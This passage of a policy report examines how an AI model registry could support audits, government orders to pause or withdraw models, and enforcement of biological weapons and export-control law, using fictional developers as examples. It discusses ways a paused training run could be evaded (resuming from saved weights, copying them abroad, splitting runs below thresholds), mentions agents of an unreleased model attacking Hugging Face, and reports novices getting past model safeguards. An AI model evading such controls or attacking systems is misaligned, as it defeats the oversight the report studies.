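The draft would require audits at least twice a year and let CAISI's director request more at any time, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The director would therefore have a reason to choose which developers to audit further. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The most contested provision was a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, not the audits.

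Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the act would require large developers to get an outside check only on whether they follow their framework, and the checker wouldn't need a licence. Very large developers would need a licensed auditor to judge whether their safety practices are adequate. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* gives the threshold for this group as $5 billion in revenue, and reports that developers covered by the bill would also have to register. If so, the bill would combine a registry and audits in one federal law.

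Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, so it doesn't need an auditor whom the developer is willing to hire. It can do this if the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine. However, the office has few safety staff, and these evaluations would compete with their other work.

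### Whether there are enough auditors

Even supporters of audits accept that few organisations can carry them out. ARI writes that there is no healthy market of independent auditors today. METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that auditors are scarce.

It is hard to keep auditors independent of developers in a market this small. Suppose ten developers pay equal fees. If one firm audits them all, it gets 10% of its audit income from each. If five firms audit two developers each, a firm that loses one client loses half its audit income. A ban on fees that depend on the findings, like the one in Illinois, doesn't help much, because the auditor still wants next year's contract.

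ARI would therefore start with government examiners and add private ones only for kinds of risk where officials certify that there are enough private examiners. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator runs, and the fund would pay the auditors. No auditor could take more than a set share of its income from one developer, and examiners would rotate. Eventually each developer would choose one auditor for each kind of risk and the government would assign a second, so officials could compare their findings.

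Fathom, a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of licensed auditors, has more faith in competition. It expects rival auditors to keep improving their methods, and the government to revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice. This could work if auditors fear losing their licences more than they want to please clients. But when developers pick their own auditors, competition could just as easily favour the most lenient ones.

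The draft Great American AI Act would have weakened the pressure on auditors by making them immune from liability for losses caused by models they had audited. ARI would allow auditors some protection while the government examines the same risks itself, but not once people are relying on the private audit.

Government examiners would have to come from the same small pool of experts, whom developers can pay far more. The draft act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay more than normal federal salaries. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, seems less well prepared, as the title of *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* suggests. The bill does require a yearly report to Congress on the auditors' independence from the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026).

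An audit will always need some help from the company, because outsiders don't know where its records are. A legal duty to cooperate gives auditors more recourse when that help is poor. METR could complain publicly if OpenAI restricted its access tomorrow, whereas an auditor facing the same restriction from a developer in Illinois in 2028 could cite a statutory right, and the attorney general might have a case.

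### Four kinds of pause

A "pause" can mean stopping a company from training a model, blocking the model's release, restricting who may use it, or withdrawing it after release. A government needs different information to order each of these.

| Order | What officials must know | Would a registry hold it? | How they could check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Who is training the model, on which computers, and with how much compute | Not if developers register at release; partly if they register before training | Cloud and data-centre records, training logs, inspections |
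| Block a release | The model's identity, its versions and its launch date | Yes, if developers must register well before release | Watching the developer's products; testing suspicious new models |
| Restrict use | Who the customers are, and whether the developer can tell them apart | Contacts at the developer, but rarely its customers | Access records and test accounts |
| Withdraw a model | Every company that serves the model and every customer with its own copy | The developer, perhaps its cloud provider, and whether the weights are public | Trying to use the model through each service |

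### Stopping a training run

Most registries would be least useful for ordering a company to stop a training run. Of the designs described earlier, only an early notification requirement like the EU's would identify both the company and the model in time.

Checking that training has stopped is difficult too. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips must stop training for 60 days but may continue to serve its existing customers. Inspectors could learn little from its electricity use, since serving customers also takes power. At the speeds assumed earlier, the chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. If inspectors could account for only three-quarters of that work, 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be unexplained, which is half of New York's threshold for a frontier model. To account for more, they would need records of what each group of chips was running and someone able to spot false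 records.

Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, so a company ordered to pause can later resume from the latest copy. It can also evade the order by sending a saved copy to a data centre abroad and continuing there. An inspector could take a digital fingerprint of the latest copy when the pause begins and check that training later resumes from the same weights, but this wouldn't rule out a second copy elsewhere.

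The order also needs to define carefully which training it covers. If it applied only to single runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a company could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and continue training the same model as a "new" project. New York's definition of a frontier model, which counts later training, would prevent this.

### Blocking a release and restricting use

Officials can more easily check whether a developer is obeying a block on release, because developers want customers to find their models. A registry that supports this power needs a minimum notice period, because if a company can register on Monday and release on Tuesday, officials have only a day to examine the entry, test the model and issue an order. A company might still release the blocked model under another name or with slight alterations, which a provenance test would help officials detect.

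A model blocked from release can still be used inside the company that built it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were copies of a model that OpenAI had never released, so an order against releasing it would not have stopped them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes the related objection that blocking models just before release doesn't control or slow development at the frontier.

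On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the department's letter required a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country, with penalties for non-compliance.

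Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the order applied only to some users, but Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't reliably screen users by nationality. Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos to selected American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models.

Officials could have learned of this problem in advance by adding one question to a registry form about whether the developer can separate its users by country, nationality or type of customer. Neither New York's form nor the 2024 proposal seems to include that question.

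### Withdrawing a model

The Anthropic case also showed how quickly a company can withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls. Both models were unavailable everywhere within about a day. Withdrawal is slower when other companies serve the model or customers run copies on their own machines. If the registry entry named the cloud providers, officials could start by trying to use the model through each one to check whether it was still available.

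Some developers might be unable to shut a model down cleanly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

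None of this works for an open-weight model. The developer can delete its own copy, and the authority can ask hosting sites to do the same, but neither has a full list of who has downloaded the weights. If 10,000 people had a copy and 99.9% of them deleted it when asked, ten copies would remain, and any of their owners could put the model back online. Hosting sites could automatically block exact copies, but a file with slightly changed weights would have a different fingerprint and get past the block.

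Officials could still forbid companies to use the model, and large companies would probably obey. That might be worthwhile if the model gives bad medical advice, but it would achieve little if the model helps people make weapons, because those people would ignore the ban. Officials can reliably stop an open-weight model only before its release, and a registry can help only if developers have to register early and state that they intend to publish the weights.

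### Who could order a pause

The EU has the clearest power of this kind now in force. Under the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer limit a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. The act defines withdrawal of an AI system as keeping it from reaching new customers, and recall as taking it back from existing ones or disabling it. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers.

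The act doesn't expressly allow the Commission to stop a training run, and its exemption for research and development would make it hard to argue that the Commission has such a power. The procedure has also been slow so far. In early December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers about the July attack.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to make a written finding, though a provisional order could come first. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), which gives little guidance on how soon or how likely the catastrophe must be. The bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July,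 and LegiScan lists no progress since then (*US HB9925*, 2026).

Senate negotiators were working on a broader power in September 2026. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The draft would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

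Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wasn't part of these talks. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), her own principles call for continuous testing by government and outside experts, with independent audits and standards that cover open-source models. The principles leave the means of enforcement to be decided later.

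The federal government currently has a voluntary 30-day review, which President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. The review takes place in the 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, but a company can release the model before the testers have finished, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

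The threshold is also classified, and the administration completed the rest of the framework in August without publishing it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) writes in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. The companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to take part, Fortune reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

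Even with a complete list of registered developers, a New York official can't tell which of their models the federal government is reviewing. The state's training-compute threshold wouldn't help, because compute is a poor guide to how a model would score on a secret hacking test. Federal reviewers, in turn, may never hear about a model if its developer doesn't volunteer it.

The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. Chatham House notes that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly because the government asked it to. ARI says that the administration is regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

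### Whether governments should have this power

Supporters of a power to pause models argue that a fine can't undo some harms. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, a penalty two years later won't help the victims. A short pause can also give people time to complete a specific task. In June an official told Axios that Anthropic's models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

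But officials will often have to act on weak evidence, and they can be wrong. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the flaw narrow and the risks no different from those of models already on sale, and if it was right, the order protected nobody.

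The order also disrupted the work of allied governments, which were using Mythos to find weaknesses in important computer systems. The EU lost its access days after getting it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it locked out allies just when they were supposed to use the model for defence. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* adds that the episode encouraged other countries to build their own AI instead of relying on America's.

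This is good evidence against using export rules as a makeshift way to pause a model, but weaker evidence against a pause power designed for the purpose, which could exempt allied cyber defenders or apply only to the flawed version.

A government could also use such a power against companies it dislikes. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. Just Security describes a general suspicion that senior officials choose favourites for personal and political reasons. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order followed concerns Amazon's chief executive had raised with the White House. Whether or not favouritism played a part, outsiders had no published criteria to check the decision against.

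ARI proposes writing the power into law with strict limits. Only named senior officials could use it. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. Judges may know little about AI, but they can make officials put their reasons in writing, and the 72-hour limit would make these orders a poor way to punish a company.

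Fathom has the opposite worry, that emergency powers come too late. It wants the government to be able to push companies to fix gaps in their safety work before a catastrophe is imminent. Such orders would naturally be based on audits. If an auditor found that Calder's virus test was too weak, officials could require a better test before the next release and might never need to order a pause.

If officials wrongly suspend a model that runs on its developer's computers, the developer can later switch it back on, as Anthropic did after less than three weeks. But no later order can undo the release of open weights. A 72-hour order would therefore probably be enough for most hosted models, while powerful open-weight models would need a mandatory testing period before release. Developers of open models would reasonably object that this puts the heaviest burden on them, and a developer in another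 country could still publish its weights without permission.

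## Enforcing biological weapons law

Legislators drafted the audit and pause powers with AI in mind. McKernon and colleagues also expected a registry to expose violations of older laws, and gave restrictions on developing biological weapons as their first example. Biological weapons laws are about people who make or keep dangerous organisms, and hardly any mention software. A registry could expose a violation only if its entries included some of what a prosecutor has to prove.

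### What the law forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its member states from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. It also requires each member to prohibit and prevent such activity on its own territory, so each needs a domestic law. The United States passed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 for this purpose. According to a note in the U.S. Code, nothing in the act is intended to restrict peaceful scientific research.

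The main offence, set out in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), has four elements and carries a sentence of up to life in prison.

| Element | What a prosecutor has to prove | What a registry entry could add |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The accused acted knowingly | At most, that a developer had seen a worrying test result |
| Conduct | The accused developed, produced, stockpiled, transferred, acquired, retained or possessed something | That somebody trained a model |
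| Material | The thing was a biological agent, a toxin or a delivery system | Nothing |
| Purpose | It was for use as a weapon, meaning for anything other than protective, research or other peaceful purposes | The purpose that the developer chose to state |

A model is not a biological agent, a toxin or a delivery system. The same chapter of the code defines agents as microorganisms and other infectious substances, and delivery systems as equipment designed to spread them. The offence therefore does not cover a company's possession of a model with dangerous biological capabilities.

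The law also punishes attempts, threats and conspiracies, as well as knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation to obtain such a weapon (general federal law on aiding a crime covers help to an individual). These offences can apply before anyone has a pathogen. If two people agree to make a weapon and train a model to help them, the model could be evidence of their plan. But the prosecutor would still have to prove what they intended, probably from their messages or a witness.

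Several related offences cover possession of physical material. They are easier to prove because they don't require a plan to attack anyone. A person can go to prison for up to ten years for knowingly possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Certain people, including fugitives and anyone with a serious criminal conviction, may not possess select agents, which are listed pathogens and toxins. Anyone else who knowingly holds a select agent without the required registration faces up to five years. Possessing the smallpox virus carries a minimum of 25 years, whatever the purpose, unless the health secretary has authorised the work.

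The offence closest to what a chatbot does is elsewhere in the U.S. Code. Section 842(p) of title 18 forbids teaching people to make weapons of mass destruction or distributing information about how to make them, even if no pathogen is involved. However, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains, the offender must either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that the recipient intends to use it for one.

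A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public normally has neither that intention nor that knowledge. Its legal position would be much worse if its staff learned that a customer was planning an attack and let the model keep answering that customer's questions. Even then, a court would have to decide whether a company "distributes" information when its model writes an answer that no employee has seen.

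### What investigators could learn from an entry

Under the 2024 design, developers would choose their types of training data from a list that includes "genetic, biological, or bioinformatics data". The developers of Evo 2, the DNA model described earlier, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, but they would choose the same option as a developer that had trained almost entirely on such viruses. A follow-up question about human pathogens would make the answer much more useful to an investigator.

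Test results are difficult to interpret as evidence of wrongdoing. A developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a weapon, and reports a high score, is probably being careful, because a developer that wanted a weapon would have no reason to report the test. If officials treated high scores as suspicious, honest companies would learn to test less.

The registry entry would include a few sentences on the model's purpose, which any group could make up. But if a developer registered a model for crop research and turned out to have trained it mainly on human pathogens, a prosecutor could use the lie as evidence that the developer had something to hide. If a dangerous model were stolen, the entry's description of its security could help investigators work out who might have been able to take it.

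The most promising way to find an actual violation would be to compare the AI registry with the government's register of laboratories. If a developer reports that its staff tested a model's advice by working with a select agent, but neither the developer nor any laboratory it names has registered to hold that agent, somebody may have committed the five-year offence. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a registered contractor that the developer forgot to mention, but the question would be specific and officials could answer it quickly. This comparison would catch careless companies more often than companies that intend to kill people.

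When a model's users commit crimes, the important evidence is in the developer's usage records. McKernon and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already use automated classifiers to look for misuse, and that some monitoring includes logging users' prompts and the model's answers. Their registry would collect a description of the monitoring, but not the logs. An investigator could use that description to learn which records probably exist and whom to ask for them.

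### A general model and a secret one

Suppose Calder, the fictional developer from earlier sections, registers a general-purpose model under the 2024 design. Calder reports training data that includes biology, test scores above those of most virologists, and customers that include universities and drug companies. An investigator who compares this entry with the criminal law finds no pathogen and no hostile purpose. Every leading general-purpose model would probably have a similar entry, so this one doesn't even give the investigator a reason to look at Calder before its rivals.

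One of Calder's 50 million users then tries to make a toxin at home. The evidence against him is in his conversations with the model, his purchases and whatever the police find in his house. Calder's classifier might flag the conversations, but it would flag many innocent ones too. If five users are planning something similar, and the classifier catches four of them but wrongly flags one in 100,000 other users, about 504 accounts are flagged and only four are real cases. Calder's staff would have to read the conversations before calling the police.

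Detectives could find Calder's emergency number and a description of its monitoring in the registry. That could save them some time, particularly if Calder were a small or foreign company. If the man had run an open-weight model on his own computer, no company would have a record of his conversations, and detectives would need the computer itself.

Suppose four people form a group called Harrow, which has no customers and no legitimate purpose. They train a small specialised model to help them make a weapon. At the speeds assumed earlier, eight rented chips would perform about 1.2 × 10²² operations in six weeks. Renting them would cost about $32,000 at $4 per chip-hour.

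Harrow wouldn't have to register this model under the 2024 design, because the model is below the compute thresholds and the group never offers it to the public, which is when registration is due. New York's act wouldn't cover it either, because Harrow has no revenue and the model is too small and specialised. If a stricter law required an entry, Harrow could ignore the law or describe the model as a tool for studying enzymes, which would look like an honest entry from a university.

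The criminal law, by contrast, may already apply to Harrow. Its members could be guilty of conspiracy even if the model turns out to be useless. The police would most likely hear of them from an informant or a supplier that found an order suspicious. Once they had a suspect, they could get a warrant for the training data and the cloud company's records, which might be excellent evidence of what the group was trying to do. The registry would help by confirming that Harrow had never filed.

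In their 2023 essay, Hadfield and colleagues asked what would happen if models became widely available to North Korea or Russia. Harrow's case would be even harder if Harrow worked for a foreign government, because that government might control the chips, the laboratory and the police.

### The lower threshold for biological models

McKernon and colleagues use a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models, a thousandth of their general threshold. They took the lower figure from a Biden executive order that President Trump has since revoked, and no federal rule now appears to require developers to report such models.

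Some well-known biological models exceed the threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Evo 2 used about 22 times that much compute, and ESM3, a 98-billion-parameter protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, used about ten times the threshold. But a model trained on a trillion tokens needs about 17 billion parameters to reach the threshold, and most biological models are smaller than that.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, would have fallen below the compute threshold. Google trained it on 128 processor cores for about eleven days, which comes to less than 2 × 10²² operations even if every core ran at full speed. AlphaFold 2 mainly benefits medicine, but it helped win its creators a Nobel Prize and shows how much a biological model can do with little compute. A compute threshold doesn't account for a model's data or the problem it solves, though the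 model's usefulness depends heavily on both.

Lowering the threshold to 10²² would cover more of these models, but it still wouldn't cover Harrow, and it would bring in more university groups that have no lawyers and don't intend any harm. The threshold also depends on what a model is "primarily" trained on. A developer that combined 2 trillion tokens of genetic sequence with 2.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text could argue that the model wasn't primarily biological, even though it had learned from as much genetic data as a model trained on the genetic sequence alone.

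A better rule would count compute spent on biological data separately and require developers to disclose their use of specific kinds of data, regardless of size. Officials could then use the registry to find the laboratories that most need advice on safeguards, which is reasonable but closer to public health work than to detecting crime.

### How much models help with biology

A high test score's usefulness as a lead also depends on whether the model helps people do laboratory work. Two studies from February 2026 reached very different results, largely because one tested people at a lab bench and the other at a computer.

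*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The people who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

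Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with individual stages. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

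The trial had only nine successes, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. On one task that required analysing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong answers, a kind of error that newer models tend to make less often.

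Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

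Zhang also found that the models often did better alone than when novices used them. The novices were evidently not getting all they could from the models, so the benefit may grow as users become more skilled, even if the models stay the same. The models have also changed. Both studies came out in February, and the laboratory trial used models that are now well over a year old.

These results suggest that in 2025 AI models helped novices much more with planning and analysis than with the practical work of handling cells and equipment. The main weapons offence requires physical material or at least a plan to obtain it, so a high score on a computer-based test is weak evidence that anyone is close to committing that offence. A registry that collected test results should record whether the developer tested people in a laboratory, people at a computer or the model alone, so that officials do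 not mistake a high score for practical ability.

### How laboratories register

The best comparison for an AI registry used to enforce biological weapons law is the Federal Select Agent Program, the laboratory register described earlier. The US health and agriculture departments run it together, and its registration is closer to a licence. According to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), a laboratory's certificate sets out what it may do with each agent and in which rooms. Officials can require an inspection before issuing the certificate. The laboratory must amend it before making any change and renew it at least every three years.

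According to the U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, everyone with access needs a security risk assessment, which is a background check the FBI carries out under a 2002 bioterrorism law. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 8,902 active assessments and denied access to 18 people.

That year the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and carried out 196 inspections, enough to visit about 85% of them once. It shared 14 security matters with the FBI for possible investigation and referred one organisation to the agriculture department's enforcement branch. It referred none to the health department's inspector general and did not suspend or revoke any registrations. In 2025 it issued 164 final inspection reports and sent 88% of them within its target of 30 business days, despite a 43-day lapse in government funding (Federal Select Agent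 Program, 2026).

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the FBI found. Fourteen referrals from 230 organisations could mean that the system detects problems early, or that most of the problems were trivial. The programme says that laboratories largely comply. The referrals came from a system with inspectors, background checks and compulsory reports of losses, so an AI registry that only collected forms would have far fewer cases to refer.

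The select agent rules also make it a crime to knowingly possess a listed pathogen without registering. If inspectors find one in an unregistered laboratory's freezer, the prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone wanted a weapon. Legislators could create a similar offence for unregistered AI models, but they would have to define a dangerous model as precisely as the rules define a dangerous organism. The rules can name each pathogen, but a list of named models would be out of date within weeks, and a threshold based on compute or test scores would be easy to dispute.

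Even under this programme, some regulated agents go unregistered. The Federal Register records at least 100 cases since 2003 in which organisations "discovered" agents they had not registered to hold. Many samples had belonged to staff who had since left. Others were labelled with out-of-date names or had sat unused for decades. The authorities learned of these samples because the organisations reported them, which somebody deliberately hiding a sample would not do.

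Registration alone also does little to stop a trusted insider. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory where such work was lawful. He died before a trial. Congress introduced the background checks in 2002. They may exclude people with a known history, but officials can't detect an intention that someone has never disclosed.

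McKernon and colleagues suggest borrowing part of this system for models that officials find to pose a serious biological, chemical or nuclear risk. Governments might run background checks and record who has access to such a model. This could work for the employees who can copy its weights, since a company can keep their number small. It would be impractical for millions of ordinary users, and impossible once the weights were public.

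Inspectors would also find it harder to detect the theft of a model than the loss of a biological agent. Laboratories reported nine losses of agents in 2024. One laboratory recovered its material, and the other eight reports turned out to involve record-keeping mistakes. Laboratories could establish this partly because a sample has a physical location. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the developer could still pass an inventory check after the theft.

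## Enforcing export controls

Export controls are the other kind of existing law that McKernon and colleagues hoped a registry would help enforce. They require a licence to send certain goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or people. A registry is more likely to help here than with biological weapons, where a prosecutor has to prove intent. An export case often depends on facts a registry could record, such as which chips a company used, where they were and who owns the company. But many of the companies with something to hide are abroad, and the registry would rely on them to report these facts themselves.

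### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

A German company in Frankfurt can buy H200s, Nvidia chips that many companies use for AI, from the United States without a licence. The seller needs a licence if the chips are going to Shanghai, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt. The seller also needs one if it knows that a German data centre will use the chips to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. Knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

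The bureau has a stated policy for each type of application. A presumption of denial means that officials normally refuse, while case-by-case review means that they consider the particular customer and the safeguards offered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person as an export even inside the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and the bureau's *Deemed Exports* treats it as an export to the person's country of nationality. If a California company shows restricted chip designs to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a temporary visa, it may need the same licence it would need to send them to China. It wouldn't need one for an engineer with permanent residence. The rule also exempts research that scientists would ordinarily publish and research that uses only public information.

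### What needs a licence in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. In January 2026 it relaxed the policy for some chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports to China case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below a set limit. Nvidia's H200 has a total processing performance of about 16,000, and its newer B200 has about 36,000.

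The exporter must certify that its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it ships to American users. An independent US laboratory must test samples to confirm that the chips match their description in the application. The applicant must also list any remote users who are located, or whose parent company is located, in China, Russia or six other places.

This easier policy covers only chips going to China. Licence applications for chips going to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, still face a presumption of denial. According to Holland & Knight (2026), exporters had been unsure whether the Bureau of Industry and Security was enforcing the rule on Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, and a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion. The bureau's *Guidance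 Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that exporters need a licence wherever the customer is, if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it couldn't import. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which the bureau concluded that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export. The November rule described earlier narrows this gap by requiring a licence above a threshold equal to about 750 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies when a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later switches to Chinese ones. Data centres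 already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export control on model weights, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the wider rule containing this control, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category for weights.

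An American company can therefore send a frontier model's weights to most countries without a licence. It would still need one to send them to a country such as Iran, or to a recipient it knew would use the model to build weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Department can also require a licence for particular models by letter, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. That order is hard to reconcile with the bureau's older position, described by Wiley Rein, that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they can't download it.

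Export controls also cover dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) says that most of the American list matches that of the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their controls to prevent chemical and biological weapons. According to FIU's *ECCN 1C351*, the list applies to any quantity and to weakened strains, including some that the select agent rules leave out. A laboratory that doesn't have to register under those rules may therefore still need a licence to post a sample abroad.

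OHSU's *Controlled Items* tells the university's researchers that the associated technology can need a licence too. If a company trained a model on unpublished methods for producing a listed virus, showing those methods to a foreign employee could be a deemed export. Published papers wouldn't raise this problem. It is less clear whether a licence would be needed if a model combined public sources into an unpublished production method and explained it to a user in another country.

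### Which registry fields would help

| Possible violation | Most useful field | Would officials have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of smuggled chips | Number, type and location of chips | The 2024 proposal asks for total computing capacity and, less firmly, number and type, but not location |
| Sale of chips to a company under hidden Chinese control | Owners and ultimate parent | New York asks for owners, with an exception for listed companies; optional in the 2024 proposal |
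| Unlicensed remote access | Cloud provider, training compute and training time | The 2024 proposal asks for the first two |
| Unlicensed transfer of weights | Where each copy is and who can reach it | The 2024 proposal asks only about security measures |
| Unlicensed release of technology to foreign staff | Nationality of staff with access to restricted material | Neither asks |
| Unlicensed transfer of knowledge about pathogens | Use of unpublished technical data on listed pathogens | The 2024 proposal asks only whether the data is biological |

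The ownership field could reveal that a developer in Singapore belongs, through two holding companies, to a firm in Beijing. Any American company that had sold the developer advanced chips without a licence would then have to explain the sale. However, the 2024 design keeps most entries confidential, so a chip seller couldn't look up a new customer's owners. The bureau would have to notice the connection and warn the seller.

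A registry field recording where developers keep their model weights would be less useful now than in early 2025. If a developer had reported keeping a copy of its model in São Paulo, an official could have checked whether it had the licence or exemption the Biden rule required. Today the developer probably wouldn't need either. The field would be useful mainly for a model under a special order, or after a theft.

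The fields for remote access look the most promising. Suppose a developer headquartered in China trains a model in the summer of 2027 and reports using 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days at a data centre in Malaysia that uses Nvidia chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. Even with faster arithmetic and very efficient software, the total would be only about 6.5 × 10²⁴. The data centre must therefore have provided more than the rule allows without a licence, so the official only has to check whether anyone obtained one.

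That check would be easiest if one department held both sets of records. Hadfield and colleagues suggested that the Commerce Department could house the registry, noting that it already handled export controls. They also thought existing export law might let the government start registering models without new legislation.

### Comparing a training run with lawful chips

The same approach could uncover smuggled chips. Suppose Tarn, a company in Shenzhen, registers its model so that it can sell it abroad. Tarn reports that training used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, so its chips must have averaged about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and averages 40% of that, Tarn needed about 58,000 chips, but American licence records show that it has received only 20,000.

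Before accusing Tarn of using 38,000 smuggled chips, an official would have to rule out several innocent explanations:

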